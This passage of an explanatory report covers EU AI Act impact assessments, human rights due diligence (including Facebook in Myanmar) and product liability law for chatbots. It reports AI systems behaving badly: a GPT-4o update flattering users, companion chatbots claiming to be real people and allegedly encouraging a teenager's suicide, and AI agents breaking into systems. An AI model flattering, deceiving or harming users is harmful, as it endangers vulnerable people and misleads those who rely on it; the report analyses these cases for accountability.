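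For most Annex III systems, providers check their own compliance. The EU wants technical standards to guide these checks, and the law presumes that a provider who follows the official standards complies. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research, by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

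### The deployer's assessment under Article 27

Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which borrows from the human rights impact assessments that some companies already carry out. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, applies to two sets of deployers:

- Public bodies, and private organizations that provide public services, must assess any Annex III use except critical infrastructure.
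- Any organization, public or private, must do so if it uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider. It must update the information when something changes. After completing the assessment, the deployer sends the results and a completed questionnaire to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act's rules on systems in use. Authorities can waive this notification requirement when they have permitted urgent use of a system for exceptional reasons such as public security.

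The authority does not have to approve the assessment. Article 27 also sets no level of harm at which the deployer must give up its plans, whereas a company framework at least ties each capability threshold to stronger safeguards.

### Article 27 applied to a bank's credit scoring

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system that first goes on sale in January 2028. The system profiles applicants, so the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply to it. The bank's assessment must cover six items, shown here with invented answers.

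| Item in Article 27 | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| (a) The process and purpose in which it will use the system | The system scores each application for a personal loan. A loan officer sees the score and decides. |
| (b) For how long and how often | Three years, on all of about 50,000 applications a year |
| (c) The people and groups it is likely to affect | Applicants, especially recent migrants and young adults with short credit histories; their partners and children; guarantors |
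| (d) The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | Wrongful refusal, higher interest, discrimination through home address, unaffordable debt, leaked financial data |
| (e) Human oversight | Officers see the main reasons for a score and can overrule it. A manager tracks how often they do. |
| (f) Measures if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A complaints team replies within 14 days and can order a new decision. The risk committee can suspend the system. |

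Items (b) and (c) supply much of the information needed to estimate n(g), the number of people exposed in each group, in the expected-harm sum. Item (d) covers severity. Testing the system helps estimate the probability of an error, but an average error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose 45,000 applicants have long credit histories, 5,000 are recent migrants, and 80% of each group are reliable, meaning they would repay a loan. Based on the system's scores, the bank refuses 5% of the reliable applicants with long histories, or 1,800 people (45,000 × 0.8 × 0.05), and 25% of the reliable migrants, or 1,000 people (5,000 × 0.8 × 0.25). Overall, the bank wrongly refuses 7% of reliable applicants (2,800 of 40,000). Over a third of the people wrongly refused are migrants, although migrants make up only a tenth of applicants.

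A tester could find this gap by splitting the results by group, but would first need to know which groups matter. A bank in a university town, for example, might worry more about students. The bank's own loan records will not reveal the gap, because they don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank could estimate these wrongful refusals by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, or by buying data on how they repaid other lenders, but Article 27 does not require it to do either.

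Some of the harms have little to do with accuracy, and a capability test would not reveal them. A refused applicant may lose the deposit on an apartment, and their partner and children, who have never dealt with the bank, would lose the home too. If the loan officer cannot explain the score, the applicant cannot tell whether it relied on a debt they paid off years ago, and has little to base a complaint on.

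The bank has the opposite weakness. It knows its customers but probably not how the model works, so for item (d) it relies on what the vendor tells it about accuracy. If the vendor never tested the system on recent migrants, the bank may list the risk without knowing how large it is.

### What applies today

The adopted Omnibus delays these duties. It postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and the AI Act Service Desk places Article 27 in Section 3. This contradicts Compliance Kit's *FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*, which describes Article 27 as unaffected and gives its starting date as August 2, 2026.

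| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Original prohibitions in Article 5 | February 2, 2025 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| Articles 6, 9 and 27 for Annex III uses | December 2, 2027 |
| Articles 6 and 9 for AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

The European Parliament and Council adopted the Omnibus on July 8, 2026, and it took effect on July 27. They blamed the delay on late standards and on member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

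Besides the delay, the Act's exemption favors older systems, designed before anyone had to assess their effects on rights. If a vendor lawfully sells one copy of a credit-scoring system before December 2, 2027, that copy and later copies of the same model are exempt until the vendor significantly changes the design. On this wording, a private bank could start using such a system in 2029 without an Article 27 assessment.

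In the meantime, EU data protection law still requires the bank to carry out an impact assessment when its use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Once Article 27 applies, the bank may copy or refer to relevant parts of that assessment in its new one, under the amended text in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*.

The official help for deployers is also unfinished. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must produce the Article 27 questionnaire, and Aona's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, written after lawmakers approved the Omnibus, describes it as still in development. The Commission was due to issue guidelines on which systems are high-risk by February 2, 2026, but it published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification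 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation to July 23 and promised a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

### The Fundamental Rights Agency's interviews

The FRA study suggests that many of the people who will have to carry out these assessments do not yet know how. Its researchers held 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They asked about systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eighteen members of the public also took part in focus groups or interviews. The fieldwork ran from summer 2024 to early 2025, soon after the Act became law.

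None of the providers or deployers assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some also tested for bias. FRA found that they overlooked rights central to their own fields. Nobody working on education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. So even assessors who work closely with the affected people can miss harms unless prompted to look for them.

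Interviewees also disagreed about which systems were high-risk, sometimes about the same one. One thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another thought safeguards had already removed the risks. Neither is a ground for exemption in the Act. A provider of software that assesses young children's reading considered this a narrow procedural task because the software was a small part of a larger system.

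Many relied on human oversight to prevent harm. But an interviewee whose organization uses AI on social insurance applications acknowledged that staff might just accept its suggestion. The bank in the example could have the same problem, so its manager should check how often loan officers overrule a score, because an officer who never does may not be providing any oversight.

One provider of employment software feared that the Act's definition of AI would push companies toward simpler statistical tools that can do just as much harm. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition left unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI. Lenders have long used this method to score credit, so a bank might argue that its scoring tool is not AI, even though a refused applicant loses the loan either way.

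The sample was small, and the five areas studied did not include banking. Interviewees did not yet have to comply, and many were waiting for guidance, so the study describes the starting point rather than the law's effects. The study also found that awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's 2020 research, and several interviewees thought the Act would help providers build better systems.

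### Deployers outside Article 27

Many organizations that use high-risk AI will not have to assess its effects on people's rights. A private company that uses AI to filter job applications does not need an Article 27 assessment unless it provides a public service. A private letting agency that uses AI to rank prospective tenants does not need one either, unless its tool evaluates their creditworthiness.

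Job applicants still get some protection, because the provider of the hiring software has to assess its risks under Article 9 and the employer has to assign competent people to oversee it. But the provider writes a single assessment to cover all its customers, and may not know that one employer will use the software in a town where most applicants are still learning the language.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed the problem. Cost is a good reason to exempt a shop with six employees from the assessment, since it would probably copy its answers from the software vendor. That reason is weaker for a private employer with 100,000 applicants a year, whose decisions may affect more people than those of many public agencies.

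### No duty to consult

Article 27 requires the deployer to identify the groups it may harm, but not to speak to them. The Act's introductory recitals suggest involving these groups' representatives but do not require it. The bank could therefore name recent migrants as a group at risk without asking any of them what happens after a refusal. Data protection law goes slightly further and requires organizations to seek people's views on the use of their data "where appropriate."

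There is reason to be cautious about a stricter rule, because few applicants know how a credit score works and a bank could consult only people likely to agree with it. Item (f) also requires the bank to plan for complaints, but these come after the harm and only from people who suspect that something went wrong. Outside scrutiny could make up for some of this, since public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documents through the market surveillance authority when they need them for their work. FRA concluded that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight, and warned that the bodies responsible for it may lack resources.

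### Systems with no fixed purpose

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which the provider describes. But a general chatbot can score loan applications even if nobody sold it for that. Under the Act, a deployer that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). A bank that used a chatbot to score loan applications would therefore need to manage the system's risks under Article 9 and complete the Article 27 assessment.

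The bank would need help from the chatbot's developer. Under the amended Article 25, the developer, as the original provider, must share technical documents, explain known failures and give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which it could do with a sentence in its terms of use. The bank would then have to rely on a separate rule that requires a written agreement with the supplier of any model built into a high-risk system.

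Shifting responsibility works best when one organization decides on the new use and can assess it in advance. It works poorly for a personal agent whose owner gives it a different task every day. The new ban on intimate images covers general systems better because it depends on more than intended purpose. It also applies when a system's design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result and the safeguards are inadequate. The provider of a general image generator therefore has to find out what its system can do to people who never use it. Lawmakers could write similar rules for other harms, but only those they can describe in advance.

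## Human rights impact assessments of companies and products

In a human rights impact assessment, the assessor takes the rights in international treaties, such as the rights to life, privacy and free expression, and asks whose rights a company's work could harm. The assessor should also talk to the people at risk, which Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not require. Mining and clothing companies were doing these assessments long before technology companies, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI* (Latonero and Agarwal, 2021).

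### The method in the UN Guiding Principles

The usual method comes from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, wrote them as the UN's special representative on the subject, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011. They create no new legal obligations, but they apply to every company, whatever its size or location. A company should:

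1. Work out whom its business could harm and which of their rights are at stake, with special attention to vulnerable groups.
2. Consult those people directly, allowing for language and other barriers. If it cannot, it should turn to independent experts, such as local human rights defenders.
3. Start with the most severe harms if it cannot deal with all of them at once.
4. Act on the findings, and give particular staff the responsibility and budget to do so.
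5. Track whether the response works, partly by asking the people affected.
6. Report formally on its response if the risks are severe.
7. Help to repair any harm that it caused or contributed to.

A company should start assessing human rights impacts before it enters a country or launches a product, and repeat the assessment when conditions change, for example when social tensions rise. It may include the assessment in its ordinary risk management, as long as it considers risks to other people as well as to itself.

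What the company owes depends on its part in the harm. The examples here are invented.

| The company's part | Example | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | A letting agency rejects tenants because of their religion | Stop, and repair the damage |
| Contributes to it | A software company gives agencies a filter for tenants' religion, and they use it | Stop its own part, press the agencies to stop, and help repair the damage |
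| Is directly linked to it | An agency breaks the software company's rules and uses its product to harass a tenant | Use what influence it has over the agency |

A company in the last row may help the victim, but the Principles do not require it to. A company's responsibility to help therefore depends on whether an assessor decides that it contributed to the harm or was only linked to it.

### Severity before likelihood

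*The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012), a guide to the Principles, explains severity in terms of scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is how grave the harm is, and scope is how many people it affects. Irremediability is any limit on restoring those people to a position at least equivalent to their position before the harm. Money counts as a remedy only if it can restore them in this way. A refund can do so for an overcharged customer, but no payment can for someone who has died.

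Likelihood can still affect the order in which a company addresses potential harms, but a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe harm lower priority.

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that handles its users' email and bills. The company's staff list three things that could go wrong in the first year. To compare them in dollars, they count a death as a $10 million loss.

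| Possible harm | Chance | People | Loss per person | Expected harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant pays bills twice | 50% | 200,000 | $20 | $2,000,000 | Yes, with a refund |
| It sends medical letters to the wrong people | 5% | 10,000 | $500 | $250,000 | Only partly |
| It gives a violent man his former partner's new address, and he kills her | 2% | 1 | $10,000,000 | $200,000 | No |

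Ranking by expected harm puts the bills first and the address last. The order reverses if the harms are ranked by how severe they are and whether they can be undone. The argument for the second ranking is that the woman gains nothing when 200,000 people keep their $20, yet the expected-harm calculation weighs her life against their savings as if she did.

Harms can be hard to rank by severity. The UN guide allows a harm to count as severe on any one of the three factors, so someone could argue that the double payments are severe because they affect so many people. The guide has no formula for weighing scope against scale. It also sets no probability below which a company may set aside a deadly risk, which becomes a serious problem when the harm is human extinction. In ordinary business, the ranking does less damage than it might because it only determines which problems take priority. An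 engineer who can fix the double payments in an afternoon doesn't have to wait until the address problem is solved.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2009, less than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or internet access at home. By January 2018, the country had about 20 million Facebook users, roughly equal to its number of internet users. Most new phones came with Facebook installed, and many people used it as their main source of news.

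In August 2017, Myanmar's military began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Reynolds (2020), in *Human rights due diligence within the tech sector*, puts the toll at more than 10,000 deaths and 730,000 refugees. UN investigators concluded in 2018 that the authorities had committed genocide. They also found that officials, military figures and some prominent monks had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Latonero and Agarwal describe one case in which the government posted pictures of dead babies and falsely accused the Rohingya of killing them.

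Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a nonprofit that advises companies, began its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) in May 2018, nine months after the campaign started. Facebook commissioned and paid for the work, and BSR kept control of the text. BSR's job was to identify and rank the actual and potential human rights effects of Facebook's presence, both good and bad, recommend what to do, and help Facebook's staff get better at managing such problems. BSR did not investigate the atrocities themselves or judge how well Facebook had carried out its own policies.

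BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, once for meetings that Facebook managed and once independently. They consulted about 60 people, including human rights defenders, digital rights activists, start-ups, government representatives and foreign investors. They also interviewed Facebook employees. BSR kept its sources' identities confidential for their safety, so readers cannot tell how many of the 60 were Rohingya.

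BSR learned things from its interviews that a test of Facebook's software would probably have missed. People in Myanmar usually spread a post by copying its text into a new one instead of pressing the share button. Phone shops often set up buyers' Facebook accounts, and some shop owners later used the login details for extortion. Local groups said that Facebook's content reviewers saw single comments without the conversation around them. Most interviewees worried more about violence than about Facebook deleting too much, and one explained that they were dealing with cases in which lives were at risk.

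BSR chose seven priorities: security, privacy, free expression, children's rights, nondiscrimination, standard of living and access to culture. For each, it considered the three severity factors, then the likelihood of harm over five years, Facebook's part in the harm, and the company's power to change the situation.

| | Threats to life and safety | Wrongful limits on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Some of the 20 million users, especially women, minorities and activists | All 20 million users |
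| Scale | Severe, with lives at risk | Less severe, though sometimes significant |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not always, since someone may already be hurt | Often, by restoring the post |
| Likelihood | High, and already happening | High for occasional mistakes, lower for a government shutdown |
| Facebook's part | Linked | Contributes when it removes posts by mistake, otherwise linked |
| Facebook's influence | Real, but limited by the country's history and conflicts | Good over its own mistakes, weak over the government |

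Limits on speech could affect more people, but BSR rated the consequences of the security threats as far graver and harder to reverse.

BSR recommended that Facebook adopt a company-wide human rights policy, build a team that understood Myanmar, and be stricter about misinformation that could lead to violence. It also recommended that Facebook publish separate figures for Myanmar, look into preserving deleted posts as evidence, and prepare for the 2020 election.

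### Linked or contributing?

The most disputed finding is that Facebook neither caused nor contributed to the security harms. BSR reasoned that users wrote the hateful posts and broke Facebook's rules by doing so. That put Facebook in the "linked" category, which carries a responsibility to act but not to compensate victims.

Ruggie, who had written the Principles, disagreed within days. *Facebook in the Rest of the World* (Ruggie, 2018) distinguishes getting a serious case wrong once or twice from persistently refusing to change despite warnings, as Facebook had done. Ruggie called the conclusion that Facebook had contributed to the harm "inescapable", and a company that contributes to harm has a responsibility to help remedy it.

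Amnesty International, in *The social atrocity* (2022), reached the same conclusion with evidence about how the product worked. Facebook's software ranked posts, predicted which ones people would pass on, and recommended groups to join. According to internal research from 2016, which Amnesty International cites from the *Wall Street Journal*, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendation tools. In a 2020 post, an employee argued that ranking content made the company responsible for harm from exposure to it, though this was one person's opinion and not a legal finding. Most of the internal papers date from after BSR had finished, but BSR already knew that software ranked the news feed.

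Its table also gives different treatment to two similar things Facebook does to other people's posts. BSR held that Facebook contributed to the harm when it wrongly deleted a post, but attributed the harm to users when Facebook's software showed a hateful post to more people. BSR could have justified the difference by studying the ranking system and showing that it had little effect on who saw hateful posts. Interviews alone could not establish how much the software had added to the harm. Latonero and Agarwal likewise argue that the usual methods fail for algorithmic products unless assessors also examine the technology and the business model behind it.

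Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) faults BSR for looking mainly to the future and passing over the UN investigators' criticisms. This complaint is largely fair, and BSR acknowledged that its priorities and recommendations concerned the future. The article also wrongly claims that BSR ignored the "directly linked" category, where BSR put most of the harms.

### What the assessment changed

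Facebook published the report on November 5, 2018, and accepted that it had not done enough. *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018) lists what the company had done that year. Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages and had begun removing misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence. In the third quarter, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar and found 63% of them before anyone reported them, up from 13% at the end of 2017.

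The assessment probably deserves little credit for this. The detection rate had already reached 52% in the second quarter, when BSR had barely started. Facebook changed its rule on misinformation in July. In August, as the UN investigators released their first findings, it banned 20 individuals and organizations, including the head of the army. One person told BSR that Facebook began to act seriously only after a letter from local groups attracted attention. BSR's questions may have added to the pressure, but journalists, activists and the UN were pressing Facebook too.

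Some later steps match BSR's advice more closely. By August 2020, Facebook had begun giving UN investigators data that it had preserved in 2018. It also adopted a corporate human rights policy. Hakim objected in *Do Not Trust Facebook to Enforce Human Rights* that the policy came eight years after the company learned how people were using its platform in Myanmar. Adopting a policy is also easier than changing the ranking software, and according to Amnesty, Facebook did little to change the basic design.

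The detection rate is a weak measure of success because it counts only the posts Facebook acted on and leaves out those it never found. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and the company removes 2,000, of which it found 1,260 by itself. It can report a detection rate of 63% while 98% of the hateful posts stay online. According to a figure cited by Amnesty International, Facebook acted on only 2% of all hate speech on its platform. That figure is not specific to Myanmar in 2018, but it illustrates why, under the Principles, companies should ask affected people whether things have improved.

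A single case with no comparison cannot show whether such assessments generally change decisions. Recording a company's plans before the assessor arrives, then checking which ones changed and why, would provide better evidence. In Myanmar, the assessment came too late to prevent the violence of 2017. The Principles call for an assessment before a company enters a market, and Amnesty International argues that an adequate one could have identified many of the risks.

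### Assessments of AI systems

Some companies have assessed their AI work in this way. Latonero and Agarwal cite an assessment of Microsoft's AI applications from its 2018 financial year, and a 2020 statement by Google's chief executive that the company conducted independent human rights assessments of new products. Both predate the general-purpose chatbots and agents now on the market. OpenAI's process for releasing Astra did not include consulting the people who might be harmed. A study of Astra comparable to BSR's would have to cover many people besides its users, such as hospital patients whose records depend on software that Astra can break into.

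The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has designed HUDERIA, a method for assessing the impact of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It grew out of a proposal by the UK's Alan Turing Institute. Before the method existed, ECNL and Data & Society, two groups that study AI accountability, warned that making it workable would take a lot of development and testing.

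The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) sets out a general approach that both governments and companies can use. Its context-based risk analysis, COBRA, helps assessors collect facts about a system's design, where it will operate and how people will use it, and identify possible harms from those facts. The assessor then draws up a plan to reduce or remove the harms. For hiring software, this would mean looking at the employer and the applicants as well as the model.

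HUDERIA includes democracy and the rule of law, so it can cover harms that no single victim could easily complain about. If so many fake constituent letters arrive that a legislator can't learn what voters want, each voter has lost very little, but their democracy works less well.

The Council's AI committee adopted the HUDERIA methodology on November 28, 2024. The Council launched a training academy and an online platform for it in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA Methodology for risk and impact assessment*. In April 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) published the methodology together with the COBRA materials. HUDERIA is not legally binding. Countries that join the Council's treaty on AI may use it, adapt it or choose something else, provided they meet the treaty's basic standards for managing risks. A company therefore does not have to use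 HUDERIA unless its national law requires it.

### Who pays, who is heard and who can read the result

Facebook paid BSR, supplied part of its evidence and commented on the work before it was final. BSR warned that the quality of its conclusions depended on the information it received. A consultant that hopes for more work has a reason to soften its criticism, and Lawfare thought the report somewhat downplayed Facebook's responsibility. Still, BSR published harsh remarks from its interviewees, and being hired gave it access to Facebook's staff. Amnesty was free to be more critical, but Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, left some of its questions unanswered. A regulator could address both problems by choosing the assessor itself and requiring the company to open its files. The Principles state only that independent verification can make a company's reporting more credible.

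Sixty people are too few to measure the opinions of 20 million users, but one well-informed person can explain that users copy and paste their posts. The bigger worry is that a company will listen and do nothing. When BSR passed on the suggestions about enforcement, it found that Facebook already knew of them or had other processes in place. Local groups had been raising concerns since 2012. They also told BSR that Facebook relied on them to find dangerous posts, though they lacked the resources to do so. More meetings would not have fixed this. BSR recommended that Facebook fund the organizations that helped it. A company could also be required to answer each suggestion publicly and explain any refusal.

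Secrecy makes these assessments harder to check. Under the Principles, a company whose business poses severe risks should publish enough for outsiders to judge its response, without endangering anyone or revealing legitimate business secrets. BSR's report shows that a company can publish a long assessment and still protect the people who spoke to the assessor, but the Principles cannot force companies to publish. When Amnesty International asked Meta whether it had carried out any human rights due diligence on Myanmar between 2011 and 2017, the company gave no information. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Facebook did an early assessment and kept it private or never did one.

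A general-purpose model may affect people in almost every country and occupation, and no company can consult them all. Under the Principles, a company with too many suppliers or customers to examine should start with the areas where the risk is greatest. BSR suggested that Facebook decide where it needed local teams by considering the severity of the human rights risks, its market share, and how much influence it could use. An AI developer could choose countries and uses in the same way and consult independent experts about the rest.

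A company's choice of criteria can greatly change which countries it assesses first. In the early 2010s, a company that ranked countries by number of users would have put Myanmar near the bottom, because so few people there were online. The country's long civil war and persecuted minorities would have been reason to start there if the company had looked at severity instead.

Even a developer that chooses well will find some harms harder to detect than Facebook's. Activists in Myanmar could read many of the posts that threatened them and send those posts to the company. People usually talk to a chatbot in private, so a minority group may not know what it tells their neighbors about them. The developer would have to test the model's answers in the local language and show them to the group, because neither could find the problem alone.

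## Product safety and liability law applied to chatbots

Much of what the public knows about harm in private chatbot conversations comes from lawsuits. Parents found the messages after a child's death and sued the company. Their claims rest on product law, which includes safety regulation and liability. Safety regulation requires makers to check that a product is safe before selling it, and provides for recalls afterward. Liability law lets victims seek compensation in court after an injury.

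Liability is also meant to make products safer. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, even if no regulator has thought of the danger. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may show lawmakers what rule is missing.

### Safety rules before and after a sale

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, allows manufacturers to sell only safe consumer products. Before selling a product, they must analyze its risks, considering who will use it, especially children, and any functions that learn or change. They must report deaths and serious injuries to the authorities. If a product proves dangerous, they must fix, withdraw or recall it. After a recall, they must normally offer at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

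These rules suit a talking toy better than a chatbot on a website. The Regulation defines a product as an "item" without mentioning software, so it is unclear whether a stand-alone chatbot counts. Recalling one would be easy because the company runs it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model three days after release, without an order from any regulator, because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later admitted that its launch checks had not included a specific test for this behavior.

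Lawmakers are now writing safety rules specifically for chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would introduce age restrictions and require chatbots to be safe by design, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

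### The EU's new liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people, including children, can be expected to use it, and any ability it has to learn after release. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so a chatbot company could not escape liability by putting a warning in its terms of use.

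The Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. It excludes free open-source software developed and shared outside any business. It also excludes information as such, so an e-book with bad medical advice is not a defective product. A company could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too. The victim's best reply is that the defect lies in the system that produced them, but courts have not yet settled this.

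Any natural person who suffers damage can claim compensation, whether or not they used the product. If a criminal exploits a security flaw in a defective product, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. The Directive is much narrower about which kinds of damage count, as these invented cases show. A "yes" assumes that the victim can prove the defect and that it caused the damage.

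| Harm | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages a user's suicide | Yes |
| A user develops a mental illness that a doctor certifies | Yes |
| An AI assistant deletes a family's only copies of its photos | Yes |
| The assistant deletes a freelancer's client files | No, because the data are for work |
| It pays its owner's savings to a fraudster | No, because the loss is only financial |
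| It reveals a stranger's medical records | No, though data protection law may help |
| A bank's software refuses loans to migrants unfairly | No, though discrimination law may help |

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), businesses that sell AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

Victims rarely know how an AI system works, so the Directive eases the burden of proof. Once someone shows that their claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the victim shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent that kind of damage, or that it obviously malfunctioned. A recall counts as evidence of a defect but does not create a presumption.

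Another presumption may matter more for chatbots. If the case is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, without explaining how the AI works internally. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, or escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time.

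Businesses worry that courts will apply the presumptions unevenly. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance. National drafts already differ. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make the presumption for complex cases easier to use, and Finland will not allow the defense that a defect was undiscoverable.

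Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken early steps, and five that had made no known progress. Germany's parliament then passed a law on October 8, which was published in the official gazette on October 27 (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). At least four of the 27 states were ready by early December. Austria had a ministry draft but still no government bill on December 4, according to Januschewsky. Victims in a late country will generally have to rely on its older law, because individuals can't normally enforce a directive against a private company.

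The new rules cover products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. A chatbot launched in 2022 could still be covered, because the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. An update counts as substantial if, for example, it changes the product's performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and makes the product more dangerous.

The Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving the idea.

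### The American test for a defective design

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the Third Restatement, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. Florida courts instead consider what an ordinary consumer would expect. California courts accept either test, and once a victim shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

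Suppose the current design of a companion chatbot contributes to two deaths a year. A safer version would stop role-play when a user mentions suicide, show a crisis line, and alert trained staff. The staff would cost $4 million a year, and interruptions to harmless conversations would cost users the equivalent of $2 million. As in the earlier email assistant example, a death counts as a $10 million loss.

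- If the safer version prevents half the deaths, it avoids $10 million in harm (2 × 0.5 × $10 million) for $6 million. Leaving it out looks unreasonable.
- If it prevents a quarter, it avoids only $5 million, and the company has a defense.

Few lawyers would present the calculation to a jury this explicitly, but it shows that a dispute over design may depend on how well the alternative design works, which neither a capability score nor a list of victims can establish. The calculation also requires less information than a full estimate of expected harm, because a court only has to compare two designs.

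Bystanders can often recover damages too. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a car with an allegedly defective drive shaft crossed the road and hit another car. California's Supreme Court let the people in the other car sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders deserve even more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose another. Courts usually require that the bystander's injury was foreseeable.

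That requirement is harder to meet when a user deliberately hurts someone. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in also concerns harm to outsiders, but the company's own agents did that damage.

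### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. What follows is his mother's account in her complaint, as the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarized it in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). He spoke mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some conversations became romantic and sexual. He grew withdrawn and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later, told one of the characters he could come home to her, and received a reply asking him to do so. He killed himself moments later.

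His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, alleging that the app's design was dangerous for children. The characters stuttered, used sounds such as "Uhm", and displayed the dots that show someone is typing. Many insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024 the app was rated for ages 12 and up. In Senate testimony, Garcia (2025) also criticized a memory feature that she said built a psychiatric profile of children. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, the company had advertised its chatbots as "AI that feels alive."

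Character.AI's founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety policies, and some Google employees had warned that users might read too much into the chatbot's words. If true, this would help show that the risk was foreseeable before Character.AI existed.

The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the Constitution protects chatbot output as speech and that the app was not a product. On May 21, 2025, she let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She also kept Google in the case, partly as the alleged maker of a component.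 She dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

Judges assume a complaint's factual claims are true when they decide whether to dismiss it, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. No jury will decide either question in this case, because the companies agreed in January 2026 to settle.

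### Raine v. OpenAI

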